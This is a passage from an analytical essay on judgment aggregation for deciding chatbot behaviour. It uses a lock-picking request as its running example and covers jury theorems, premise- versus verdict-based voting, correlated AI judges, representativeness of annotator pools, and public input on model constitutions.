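
Composition consistency implies neutrality, as Berker and colleagues note, so limits on neutral rules also apply to composition-consistent ones. Neutrality requires that if two combinations swap places on every ballot, they also swap places in the result. Separate votes often cannot meet this requirement. Suppose one voter ranks the combinations yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes, no-no and another has the reverse order. If yes-no and no-yes swap places on both ballots, neither voter's answer to either sub-question changes, so separate votes must give the same result as before. If that result is yes-no alone, it violates neutrality, which requires no-yes alone after the swap.

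Xia, Lang and Ying, in *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, prove that majority voting in sequence is neutral with two yes/no questions, provided that ties produce several winners, but not with three or more. They also show that if a sequential rule for yes/no questions always picks a single winner and is either neutral or efficient, that winner must be at least one voter's first choice. The election of the three officials does not meet this condition, because the team of three A candidates is no voter's first choice.

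Xia and Lang's *A Dichotomy Theorem on the Existence of Efficient or Neutral Sequential Voting* extends the analysis to ties and questions with more than two answers. It shows that, except with two yes/no questions, only three kinds of separate or sequential rule are neutral: those under which one person's first choice always wins, one person's last choice always wins, or every combination always wins. All three satisfy composition consistency, but none would be useful to the company. So with more than two yes/no questions, no other form of separate voting can match a composition-consistent rule on every set of separable rankings.

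Separate voting makes sense only for certain ballots, and the neutrality results compare two sets of ballots only if both are separable or fit a common order. The conclusion still holds for any composition-consistent rule that accepts all rankings, because such a rule is also neutral on those ballots. It does not mean that separate votes conflict with the axiom on every set of ballots. When all voters rank by the same questions in the same order, majority votes on yes/no questions agree with every rule that elects Condorcet winners, however many questions there are.

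If the axiom itself applied only to ballots that suit separate voting, the argument from neutrality would no longer be enough. Grouping clones can leave three options, such as "answer", "refuse because of p" and "refuse because of q". These are not the possible combinations of answers to any two questions, so choosing among them would require another rule. The example with the three officials avoids this difficulty because it requires only a choice between two teams, and all the voters agree on that choice.

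Separate votes do satisfy a weaker kind of neutrality. In *Strongly decomposable voting rules on multiattribute domains*, Xia, Lang and Ying show that if the rule for each question treats its answers alike, renaming the answers to each question simply renames the result in the same way. Benoît and Kornhauser consider a similar condition too weak, because they think a rule should judge whole outcomes by where voters rank them. For the chatbot, the weaker condition seems sufficient. Yes-no and no-yes give different explanations for a refusal, and the company has no special reason to treat them as interchangeable. It has more reason to worry about adopting one combination of answers when there is another that every panel member prefers.

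## Which procedure reaches the right answer more often

Some sub-questions, such as whether a way of opening locks is already public, have a true answer whatever the panel thinks. When the sub-questions are of this kind, the company can judge a procedure by how often it leads to the right policy.

The usual starting point is *Condorcet's jury theorem*. It assumes that an odd number of people vote on a yes/no question and that each is right with the same probability *c*, strictly between one half and 1, independently of the others. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If *c* is 0.65, a majority of three people is right 72 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The larger group does better because the share of its members who vote correctly is usually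 close to 65 per cent and rarely falls below half.

### Two sub-questions and a verdict

*Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz's short version of their *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006), applies the jury theorem to decisions with the same structure as the chatbot's. Each member has probability *c* of being right about p and, independently, the same probability of being right about q. When the true answers are both yes, a member normally reaches the right verdict only by being right about both, which has probability *c*². This is below one half whenever *c* is below about 0.71, the square root of one half. By the jury theorem, a large group voting on the verdict will then almost always get it wrong, while the premise-based procedure will almost always get it right because a majority is right about each sub-question.

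The table applies their formulas to *c* = 0.65. The last row assumes that the true answer to each sub-question is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other.

| True answers | Right policy | Three people, premise-based | Three people, verdict-based | 101 people, premise-based | 101 people, verdict-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and q both yes | answer | 51.6% | 38.5% | 99.8% | 5.8% |
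| Only one is yes | refuse | 79.8% | 86.8% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| Both no | refuse | 92.1% | 95.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Average | | 75.8% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 76.5% |

The verdict vote does well in the middle rows because it is biased towards refusal. Even when both answers are truly yes, only 42 per cent of members accept both, so a large panel that votes on verdicts refuses almost every request. A company that always refused without consulting anyone would be right 75 per cent of the time here, and the large panel is right about as often. Enlarging a panel from three members to 101 makes its verdict votes slightly less accurate.

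With three people, the verdict-based procedure is more accurate unless the true answer to each sub-question is yes more than about 57 per cent of the time. With 101 people, it is more accurate only if the true answer to each is yes less than about one time in 400. This fits Bovens and Rabinowicz's general finding that the premise-based procedure is usually better, but the verdict-based procedure can be more accurate when the group is small, its members are not very accurate and the true answers to the sub-questions are rarely yes.

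The two procedures also differ in how often they make each kind of mistake. On average, the three-person panel gives 12.1 per cent wrong answers and 12.1 per cent wrong refusals under the premise-based procedure, compared with 7.6 and 15.4 per cent under the verdict-based one. For a panel this small, the company should therefore prefer the verdict-based procedure unless a wrong refusal is at least 1.4 times as bad as a wrong answer.

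### Being right for the right reasons

A group can reach the right verdict by mistake. For example, the model should refuse if the purpose is legitimate but the answer adds a lot to what is public. The panel will decide on refusal if it gets both sub-questions right, but also if it wrongly judges the purpose illegitimate. Under the premise-based procedure, a panel of three correctly refuses for the right reasons 51.6 per cent of the time and by mistake 28.2 per cent of the time.

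Bovens and Rabinowicz show that the premise-based procedure is always at least as good if right answers count only when they are reached for the right reasons. The verdict-based procedure then needs a majority who are each right about both p and q. The premise-based procedure needs only a majority who are right about p and a majority who are right about q, and these can be different people. For three people, the chance of being right for the right reasons is 51.6 per cent with the premise-based procedure and 38.5 per cent with the verdict-based one, whatever the true answers. For 101 people, the chances are 99.8 and 5.8 per cent.

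Pettit has reason to prefer this standard, since he wants groups to give reasons that outsiders can dispute. It also matters if the company will reuse the panel's answers, because a mistaken belief that led to a correct refusal can lead to a wrong one in a later decision. If the company will use only the verdict, the other standard seems more relevant. Bovens and Rabinowicz also mention a philosophical defence of that other standard. On one view, knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable method, so the verdict vote may be the better source of collective knowledge where it is more reliable.

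### How far the 71 per cent threshold can move

The threshold rises with the number of conditions. With *K* conditions, a member is right about all of them with probability *c*^*K*, so *c* must exceed about 79 per cent for three conditions and 93 per cent for ten. When members are better at one question than another, the product of their accuracies must exceed 0.5. A panel whose members are 90 per cent accurate on p and 60 per cent on q passes, because 0.9 × 0.6 is 0.54.

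Near the threshold, a verdict vote becomes less accurate only gradually as the group grows. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List (2002) calculates how often majority answers contradict one another when each member has a 49 per cent chance of accepting both conditions, as happens at *c* = 0.7 if both are true. His figures imply that a verdict vote would be right about 42 per cent of the time with 101 members and 22 per cent with 1,501.

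List also warns that these results depend heavily on each member's two answers being independent. If everyone who is right about p is also right about q, a member reaches the right verdict with probability *c*, and the two procedures always agree. Partial dependence can be enough for the verdict vote to reach the right answer. At *c* = 0.65, more than half the members will be right about both questions if the correlation between being right about p and being right about q is above about 0.34. A correlation that high could easily arise if some requests are clearer than others.

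When either condition is enough for a positive verdict, voting directly on the verdict is most likely to go wrong if neither condition holds. In Kornhauser and Sager's criminal appeal, a conviction should stand only if both grounds for reversal fail. If neither ground is sound and judges are 65 per cent accurate on each, only 42 per cent will see that both fail. A large court voting on the verdict would therefore wrongly reverse the conviction.

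The way the company divides the decision also affects accuracy. Suppose it replaces q with "do p and q have the same answer?" A member answers this correctly if she is right about both p and q or wrong about both, and the probability of that is only 54.5 per cent. When both conditions are met, a panel of 101 now reaches the right policy about 82 per cent of the time, down from 99.8 per cent with the original questions. The company therefore has a reason to choose, among logically equivalent divisions, the one whose questions its members are best at answering.

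### Members who share a goal and vote strategically

These calculations assume that people vote honestly. A stakeholder who wants a particular policy may vote dishonestly to get it, but even someone who only wants the right policy can have a reason to vote against her own judgement.

Suppose a member of the 101-person panel accepts p and rejects q, and everyone else votes honestly on the verdict. Her vote matters only if the other hundred split evenly. An even split is unlikely in any case, but it is far more likely if p and q are both true, because each person then has a 42 per cent chance of accepting both, compared with at most 23 per cent otherwise. The split would therefore be much stronger evidence than her own doubt about q, and she should vote for the model to answer. In Dietrich and List's earlier model, nobody gains by lying in a verdict vote, because each person wants the group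 to agree with her existing judgement. Here she wants the group to be right, so she should consider what an even split would imply about p and q.

If everyone with mixed evidence followed this reasoning, the panel would answer too often. But if people who accept exactly one condition vote yes 30 per cent of the time, support for answering at *c* = 0.65 is about 56 per cent when both conditions are met, 39 per cent when one is and 26 per cent when neither is. A verdict vote by a large panel then gives the right policy in all three cases, although if the same people voted honestly, the panel would almost always refuse.

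De Clippel and Eliaz (2013), in *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, prove that when members share a goal and have independent evidence, a large enough group voting on the verdict can almost always bring its chance of being right as close to certainty as it likes. The strategies that achieve this can also form an *equilibrium*, in which no member could improve the expected result by voting differently. The proof builds on economist Andrew McLennan's result that the best strategy a group with a common goal can share is always an equilibrium.

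They also prove that voting on sub-questions is at least as good as voting on the verdict for a group of any size. Any equilibrium of the verdict vote can be reproduced under the premise-based procedure if each member submits answers to the sub-questions that imply the verdict they would have voted for. The premise-based procedure can therefore produce every equilibrium outcome that the verdict vote can, and sometimes more.

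One of their examples has three voters and three conditions, and the right decision is yes if at least two conditions hold. In the most likely situation, the first and third hold. Each voter notices both with probability one half, and otherwise notices only one of them. A voter who notices only the first cannot tell whether she has missed the third. If the group votes on each condition separately, she can contribute what she saw, and another voter can supply the rest. Voting directly on the decision gives the wrong answer about 17 per cent of the time when voters use the best shared strategy, while voting honestly on the conditions gives the wrong answer 12.5 per cent of the time.

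The favourable result for verdict votes is mostly theoretical for a stakeholder panel, because members would need to know roughly how accurate the others are and how they vote, and then mix their own votes in the right proportion. De Clippel and Eliaz show that a good equilibrium exists, but a group can also get stuck in a bad one. For example, if everyone always votes no, no single member of a panel of three or more can change the result.

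### Choosing a rule that rewards honesty

In *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014) look for voting rules that make honesty an equilibrium and use all the members' evidence. They often find that a *quota rule* does this, accepting each claim if enough people support it. The right quota depends on how likely the claims were beforehand. Suppose nine in ten people who ask about locks have a legitimate purpose, and panel members are 65 per cent accurate. A panel of 11 should then accept p if at least four members do, because seven doubters are not enough to outweigh the initial odds.

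An earlier version in Bozbay's *Bargaining and Judgment Aggregation* (2012) distinguishes voters who want correct answers to both sub-questions from voters who want only the correct action. Only a quota rule works for the first kind. For the second kind, the rule may need exceptions when an action requires both conditions.

For example, the three stakeholders accept both p and q by two to one. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, one vote for and one against cancel out, and the remaining vote makes the chance that p is true *c*. The same is true of q, so the chance that both are true is *c*². The model should therefore answer only if *c* is above 0.71. If the stakeholders are 65 per cent accurate, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one condition fails, so refusing is more likely to be right. The premise-based procedure answers anyway, because it treats each narrow majority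 as certain.

Of all the ways to combine three such people's judgements, the most accurate is to answer only if both conditions pass and at least one passes unanimously. This rule's average accuracy is 77.6 per cent, compared with 77.0 for the verdict vote and 75.8 for the premise-based procedure, so the company would gain much more from a larger or better-informed panel than from a better rule. The exceptions matter less on larger panels. If a panel of 101 people accepts each condition by 66 to 35, for example, both are almost certainly true.

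De Clippel and Eliaz object that the company would need to know the initial odds and its members' accuracy precisely, and would have to change the quotas whenever these changed. Quotas have another problem when the answer to one sub-question limits the answer to another. Suppose the panel votes on whether a method is published and whether it is easy to find, and anything easy to find must be published. A member could have evidence that the method is easy to find, but also evidence that it is unpublished. Bozbay (2015), in *Truth-tracking judgment aggregation over interconnected issues*, shows that no quota rule makes honest voting use all the evidence in such cases, and that no rule of any kind does if voters want correct answers to both questions. The chatbot's p and q avoid this problem because neither answer limits the other.

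### Answers on a scale

Some questions about model behaviour need a number or grade instead of a yes or no. Dietrich and List (2026) extend the jury theorem to these questions by taking the median answer to each one separately. They begin with Francis Galton's 1907 report that about 800 people at a fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198.

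Their Theorem 4 assumes that members judge independently given the true answers, that they all have the same chance of making each error, and that they are competent on every question. A competent member is less than 50 per cent likely to guess too low and less than 50 per cent likely to guess too high. Under these assumptions, the median becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its chance of being exactly right approaches 1.

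Members can meet this standard even if they are rarely right. Suppose panellists rate how dangerous a piece of information is from 0 to 10, and the true rating is 4. If each person has a 40 per cent chance of rating it too low, a 40 per cent chance of rating it too high and a 20 per cent chance of choosing 4, the median of a large panel will almost certainly be 4. But each person needs some chance of being exactly right, so the theorem suits ratings on a scale of grades better than estimates of a weight to many decimal places.

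Large groups would avoid the discursive dilemma if their members were competent on every question, including the verdict, because the group's answers would all become correct, and correct answers are consistent with each other. In the chatbot example, people who are independently 65 per cent accurate on p and q are only 42 per cent accurate on r when both conditions are met. The theorem therefore does not apply to r, and a large panel will still almost always contradict itself.

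Dietrich and List call the assumptions of Theorem 4 "very unrealistic". They can relax the requirement that everyone be equally accurate, since a large group is nearly certain to be right if its members are competent on average. They also point to work on panels with a known bias. If people tend to exaggerate danger, the company can take a point below the median, provided it knows how much they exaggerate.

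Shared evidence is a deeper problem, because panellists who have all read the same article claiming that a method is secret may make the same mistake. Their judgements can still be independent given the article, but we can then no longer assume that each panellist is more likely to be right than wrong, because most of them will probably be wrong if the article is misleading.

Theorem 5 therefore assumes only a *tendency* to be competent. A member's accuracy may fall below one half in some situations, but it must be no more likely to fall below by any given amount than to exceed one half by the same amount. Larger groups are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches certainty only if members are competent in every situation.

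Suppose each member judges q with 65 per cent accuracy when the evidence is sound, which is the case for nine requests in ten, and with 35 per cent accuracy when it is misleading. One person is then right about q 62 per cent of the time, a panel of three 67 per cent and a panel of 101 89.9 per cent. No panel can pass 90 per cent, because a larger panel is more likely to be wrong when the evidence is misleading. If p has the same problem independently, even a huge panel using the premise-based procedure will be right only 81 per cent of the time when both conditions are met.

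### Questions with and without a true answer

There is a true answer to how dangerous a piece of information is, even if nobody knows it yet. The same is true of whether a method is already published, how much a model's explanation would help a burglar, and what share of people who send a certain request mean harm. For some of these questions, the company can check its panel's accuracy on past cases with known answers to find out whether the theorems apply.

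Whether a chatbot's tone is acceptable may have no true answer beyond what the people concerned find acceptable. The same goes for how much risk of burglary is worth accepting for the convenience of people locked out of their homes. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that the right decision is sometimes just whatever a legitimate procedure produces, but they add that people who lose a vote often think the majority made a mistake about the group's own goals, which would make no sense if the vote had created the right answer. Some moral questions may also have true answers that don't depend on the vote, but nobody can test whether panellists get them right more than half the time. If panellists are right less than half the time, the jury theorem predicts that larger groups do worse.

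Many sub-questions combine a factual estimate with a value judgement. "Does the requester plausibly have a legitimate purpose?" depends partly on what share of such requesters mean harm and partly on how large a share is too large. The company can ask about these separately, taking the median of informed estimates for the share and letting the wider panel vote on the limit. The accuracy results support using the median for the share, but they give no reason to think that the vote on the limit is correct, so that vote has to be justified by fairness or by the panel's right to decide.

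A verdict vote cannot separate mistakes about facts from disagreements about values. Suppose a model should give a blunt answer only if it is medically accurate and its tone is acceptable. The answer is accurate, 65 per cent of the panel recognise this, and 60 per cent find the tone acceptable. If these opinions are independent, only 39 per cent support giving the answer, so a verdict vote rejects it even though it is accurate and most of the panel accept its tone. With separate votes, doctors could judge the accuracy and patients the tone. This is a strong argument for the premise-based procedure when a decision involves both facts and values, as long as people's views on tone do not depend on whether the answer is accurate. A patient who would accept bluntness only in an answer she could trust does not have separable preferences, and she would need to know the doctors' finding before she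 voted.

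## When the people asked are correlated or unrepresentative

A company's choice of whom to consult can determine whether the discursive dilemma appears. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 20 per cent of the chatbot's users pick locks as a hobby. These hobbyists are much keener than other users to answer surveys, so they make up 70 per cent of the *stakeholder pool*, the people the company hears from.

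| | Accept p | Accept q | Accept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Other users | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Stakeholder pool | 70.5% | 70.5% | 51% |
| All users | 63% | 63% | 36% |

In the pool, majorities accept p, q and the verdict, so the company sees a consistent case for answering. Among all users, majorities still accept p and q, but 64 per cent think the model should refuse. The company learns the correct majority view on both sub-questions but misses the contradiction.

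### How often the dilemma appears

List calculated how often majority votes on p, q and r contradict one another if each person independently holds one of the four permitted judgement sets with fixed probabilities. The first four columns of the table give those probabilities, and the rest give the chance of a contradiction.

| Accept both | Only p | Only q | Neither | 11 people | 101 people | 1,501 people | Limit |
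|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 22% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 26% | 25% | 25% | 24% | 24% | 34% | 61% | 100% |
| 24% | 27% | 25% | 24% | 21% | 24% | 17% | 0 |
| 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% | 36% | 58% | 78% | 100% |
| 51% | 20% | 20% | 9% | 34% | 42% | 22% | 0 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1% | 62% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | 100% |

When all four sets are equally likely, the chance of a contradiction approaches one quarter as the panel grows, as already stated. The chance tends to certainty if each person is more than 50 per cent likely to accept p and more than 50 per cent likely to accept q, but less than 50 per cent likely to accept both. If any of these three probabilities is on the other side of 50 per cent, the chance tends to zero. Moving one percentage point from "neither" to "both" therefore changes the limit from a quarter to certainty. But convergence can be slow, and after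 that shift a group of 1,501 people still avoids a contradiction 39 per cent of the time.

The published version, *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (List, 2005), also covers the case where every possible division of the group among the judgement sets is equally likely. For a large group, the chance of a contradiction is then one in eight, because p and q both pass in a quarter of the divisions, and in half of those no majority accepts both.

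List concludes that the dilemma is likely under plausible conditions, but there is little evidence about which conditions are typical. Liu and Xia say data are scarce because the groups that vote on linked questions, such as courts, make few decisions and have to protect privacy. List's closest real example is a 1990 referendum in California. Voters accepted two of three related environmental proposals and rejected the third, but fewer than 6 per cent of those sampled supported that exact combination. If there had also been a vote on the combination itself, it would presumably have failed, contradicting the results on the three proposals.

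Liu and Xia drop List's assumption that everyone has the same probabilities. In their model, people's underlying leanings can differ and be related in any way, and only the random variation around those leanings is independent. An adversary then picks each person's leanings from a fixed range to make a contradiction as likely or as unlikely as possible. As the group grows, the chance of a contradiction either is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, or stays above some fixed level.

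One of their examples uses the same linking rule as the chatbot. If each person has a 64 to 70 per cent chance of accepting both conditions, and the other three judgement sets are equally likely, contradictions disappear exponentially fast as the group grows. In another, the probabilities range from 25 per cent for each of the four sets to 4 per cent for rejecting both conditions and 32 per cent for each of the other three. Contradictions then persist in groups of any size, whatever the adversary does.

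Some agendas seem much safer. In *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision*, Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven (2014) model people who each rule out some possible states of the world, then revise their views by averaging them with those of like-minded others. Someone becomes inconsistent by ruling out every possibility. The chance of this is always below 2 per cent, and it falls as the group or the number of basic facts grows. This gives little reassurance about the chatbot panel, where only three majorities have to clash, whereas in the model a majority has to reject every possible state of the world.

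### Identical separate votes, opposite verdicts

Recruiting a pool that matches the public on each sub-question would not be enough to solve the company's problem, as original calculations show. Suppose 66 per cent of people say yes to p and 66 per cent say yes to q. The share who accept both could then be anything from 32 per cent (66 + 66 − 100, the same arithmetic as for the original three stakeholders) to 66 per cent.

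| | Accept both | Only p | Only q | Neither | Vote on p | Vote on q | Vote on r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool with sweeping views | 66% | 0 | 0 | 34% | 66% yes | 66% yes | 66% yes |
| Pool with unrelated views | 44% | 22% | 22% | 12% | 66% yes | 66% yes | 56% no |
| Pool with single objections | 32% | 34% | 34% | 0 | 66% yes | 66% yes | 68% no |

The premise-based procedure makes the model answer in all three cases, while the verdict-based procedure makes it answer only when views are sweeping. The median rule makes it refuse only when each objector has only one objection, because only then is the majority for refusal larger than the majorities for p and q. If the company knows only the separate votes, it can't work out what the verdict-based procedure or the median rule would decide.

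Surveys often fail to show how many people accept both p and q. To keep a questionnaire short, a company might ask half its respondents about p and the other half about q. Even with millions of respondents, it could then know only that the share accepting both lies within a range 34 points wide. If 1,000 randomly chosen people answer both questions, the company can count those who accept both and estimate the share with a margin of error of about three points. The problem gets worse with more questions. If 66 per cent accept each of three conditions, the share accepting all three could be anything from zero to 66 per cent.

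If doctors judge whether an answer is accurate and patients judge its tone, nobody learns how many patients would accept the final policy. The company could avoid this problem by asking everyone both questions, and still use only the doctors' answers to decide about accuracy.

### What correlated respondents add

A large pool can contain surprisingly little information if its members tend to give the same answers. Suppose n answers all vary by the same amount, and any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the answers were independent. The average is therefore only as precise as the average of

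n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. This number is the *effective sample size*, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. For 1,000 respondents with a correlation of 0.05, it is 1,000 divided by 50.95, or about 20. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a million respondents are worth no more than 20 independent ones.

Even a correlation of 0.05 can mean that a large pool contains few separate opinions. Suppose the company recruits 50 people from each of 20 online communities, and the members of each community all think alike. The average correlation over all pairs is about 0.05, and the company has heard only 20 opinions, each repeated by 50 people. More members of the same communities would add nothing, but members of new communities would help. The ceiling of 1/ρ therefore applies only if new recruits are as closely correlated with the pool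 as its existing members are.

Correlation between people also changes how often the dilemma appears. Suppose each person has a 55 per cent chance of accepting both conditions, a 20 per cent chance of accepting only p, a 20 per cent chance of accepting only q, and a 5 per cent chance of accepting neither. According to List's figures, a group of 1,001 independent people contradicts itself less than once in a thousand votes. If those people come from 11 like-minded communities of 91, the risk is 30 per cent, the same as for 11 individuals. Correlation can also lower the risk when a large independent group is nearly certain to contradict itself. In the last row of List's table, the same 11 communities would reduce the risk from nearly 100 to 62 per cent.

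The formula applies when the company uses a pool's answers as evidence, either about what a wider population thinks or about a matter of fact. It does not justify discounting people's votes because they agree. If everyone affected takes part, the result records their opinions accurately, however similar those opinions are.

For matters of fact, the problem is shared mistakes, and most recent measurements of them cover AI models used as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It used 1,000 items from the main dataset and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A second method that does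 not assume equal correlations gave almost the same figure.

The majority of the nine-model panel was right 72 per cent of the time, but Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns predicted about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Giving the more accurate models more weight barely helped. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

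An "error" in this test can just mean siding with a human minority on an ambiguous sentence. But the effective number of judges was only about 2.7 on items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, and about 2.0 in a separate test with fixed right answers. Kohli's estimate for people is higher, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes from ten labels. This estimate is rough because he drew the labels from the pooled answers rather than following individual annotators.

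Other panels of AI judges give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations used to check product data. The correlation between errors averaged 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a new family to the panel helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members, whereas the panel in Kohli's main test only matched its best member. *RoPoLL* (2026) found average correlations between judges of 0.49 on two datasets with human reference labels and 0.71 on a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled. By the same formula, any number of such judges would be equivalent to at most about two independent judges on the first two datasets, or 1.4 on the third.

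Shared mistakes also make agreement less reassuring. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should disagree. If 20 advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet there are at least two votes on each side in about 61 per cent of cases. If a real panel splits this way much less often, and easy questions and differences in accuracy don't explain it, its members may be making the same mistakes. A company could run this check on its stakeholders' answers to q, in case they have all relied on the same misleading article.

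### Different annotators, different models

AI developers pay annotators to rate or compare models' outputs, then use those ratings in training. PRISM, a dataset Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, was an attempt to collect more representative feedback. More recent work tests whether the choice of annotators changes the model.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. People who saw the same response disagreed in about 85 per cent of cases. Men rated responses as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants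 did.

The researchers then trained separate versions of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points higher with liberal feedback |
| White and Black | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points higher with White feedback |
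| Female and male | Toxicity | 3.4 points lower with female feedback |

These differences are modest but statistically clear. They do not show that one group gives better feedback, because they depend on GPT-4o-mini's standard of toxicity and emotional awareness, although it agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time. Opinions also varied a lot within each group, so the women or conservatives recruited under a quota will not all share one view.

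How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whom they asked. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 when they used majority votes and 0.039 when they used only responses on which all raters agreed. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Some of the gap may come from the amount of data, since majority voting turns 5,475 toxicity ratings into at most 1,761 labels.

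Because each person rated all five qualities, the data also show how judgements overlap. Of the responses that participants found emotionally aware, they rated 20.8 per cent as toxic and 33.5 per cent as stereotypically biased. A company that wanted responses to be both emotionally aware and non-toxic would need this information, and would not get it by assigning each quality to different annotators.

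Summary results can hide the effect of choosing different annotators. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares labels from ordinary crowdworkers with labels from screened experts. Both pools ranked a small set of models in the same order, yet they disagreed widely about individual responses. The choice of pool also shifted the models' win rates enough that a ranking of more models would probably have differed between the pools. Agreement about the overall ranking is little help to a company deciding which individual requests its chatbot should answer.

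Whether an unrepresentative pool is a defect depends on why the company consults people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three purposes for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method. If they merely extend the designers' own judgement, they don't need to represent anyone else. If they provide evidence, the need for representation depends on whether that evidence concerns the community's moral views or some independent fact. If they have authority to decide on the public's behalf, representation is a matter of fairness. But the paper points out that nobody elected such a pool or consented to its authority, so its only basis for deciding is that it is randomly chosen and representative.

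Linked sub-questions can serve different purposes, since some are factual and others concern values. People chosen for their knowledge of locks may be the wrong people to decide how much risk of burglary to accept.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

*Reweighting* gives more weight to people from groups that the pool under-represents. In the hobbyist example, the company can count each hobbyist as 0.29 of a person and everyone else as 2.67. The share accepting both conditions then falls from 51 to 36 per cent, and the hidden dilemma appears. This works because every respondent answered both questions and because, within each group, those who responded think like those who didn't. Reweighting also reduces precision. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is about 460 for these 1,000 respondents.

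Reweighting fails if the company adjusts only for the answers to separate questions. Suppose the public resembles the pool with single objections, but the company has recruited the pool with sweeping views. Both have 66 per cent support for p and for q, so the weights stay the same and the company still sees a majority for answering. Weights for age or sex would help only if those traits predicted which people accept both conditions. Weighting also cannot supply the views of a group missing from the pool.

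Random selection can deal with differences that nobody thought to measure. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest that AI developers borrow methods for choosing citizens' assemblies, including work by Flanigan and co-authors. These methods draw members by lot while meeting quotas for traits such as age and sex. If the same members answer every sub-question, the company can see how their answers overlap. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest letting stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their say to others, and note that some affected people, such as small children, need someone to speak for them.

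Quotas guarantee balance only on the traits they list. To guarantee the right overlap, the company would need a quota for each complete judgement set, and ten yes/no sub-questions allow 1,024 such sets. It would also need to know in advance how common each set is, which is what it is trying to find out. Without such quotas, the overlap is right only on average, and assemblies are often small. In a random sample of 100 people, a finding that 44 per cent accept both conditions has a margin of error of about ten points, so the company could not tell which verdict most of the public supports. If most people decline the invitation, the lottery also represents only those willing to take part.

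Simulated respondents would be cheap enough that a company could ask them every question. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) uses language models to rate safety in different demographic contexts, with 43,050 samples covering 14 subjects such as privacy and self-harm. To replace a stakeholder pool, simulated people would need to reproduce both the average answer to each question and the way real people's answers fit together. They may not manage this, because Ali and colleagues cite a study in which 21 leading models had far less varied preferences than 15,000 people in five countries. A thousand personas generated by one model may also share that model's errors. If the personas were as correlated as Kohli's judges, all thousand would be worth fewer than three independent respondents. A company could test the method by having real people answer a few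 linked questions and comparing their judgement sets with the simulated ones.

Even a good sample of people answers only a sample of the questions that will arise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe three ways a model trained on human feedback has to generalize: from the responses people rated to new responses, from the chosen prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled annotators to a wider population. Qiu's theory of representative social choice addresses this kind of problem by treating a collective decision as something to learn from a sample of people and issues. But if each person answers about only one of several linked issues, more data will make the estimate of each majority more precise without showing how much the majorities overlap.

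Better sampling also cannot remove a contradiction that exists in the population, because a perfectly representative pool reproduces the public's majorities, including any that conflict. The company with too many hobbyists in its pool had consistent majority answers until it corrected the sample. The corrected answers reflect what its users think, but they conflict, so the company has to choose between the procedures.

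## How methods for setting model behaviour combine judgements

Developers who consult people about a chatbot's behaviour face the same choice of procedure, though they rarely describe it that way. Some ask people to vote on written principles, which work like sub-questions. Others ask people to compare responses to particular requests, which is closer to voting on verdicts.

### Voting on written principles

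The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models on a list of principles called a constitution. In 2023 it worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to let members of the public write one. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report recruiting 1,002 adults in the United States, balanced by age, gender, income and region but not by race. They kept only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot participants without that background had often submitted unusable answers.

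Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time, and could propose their own after casting 30 votes. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

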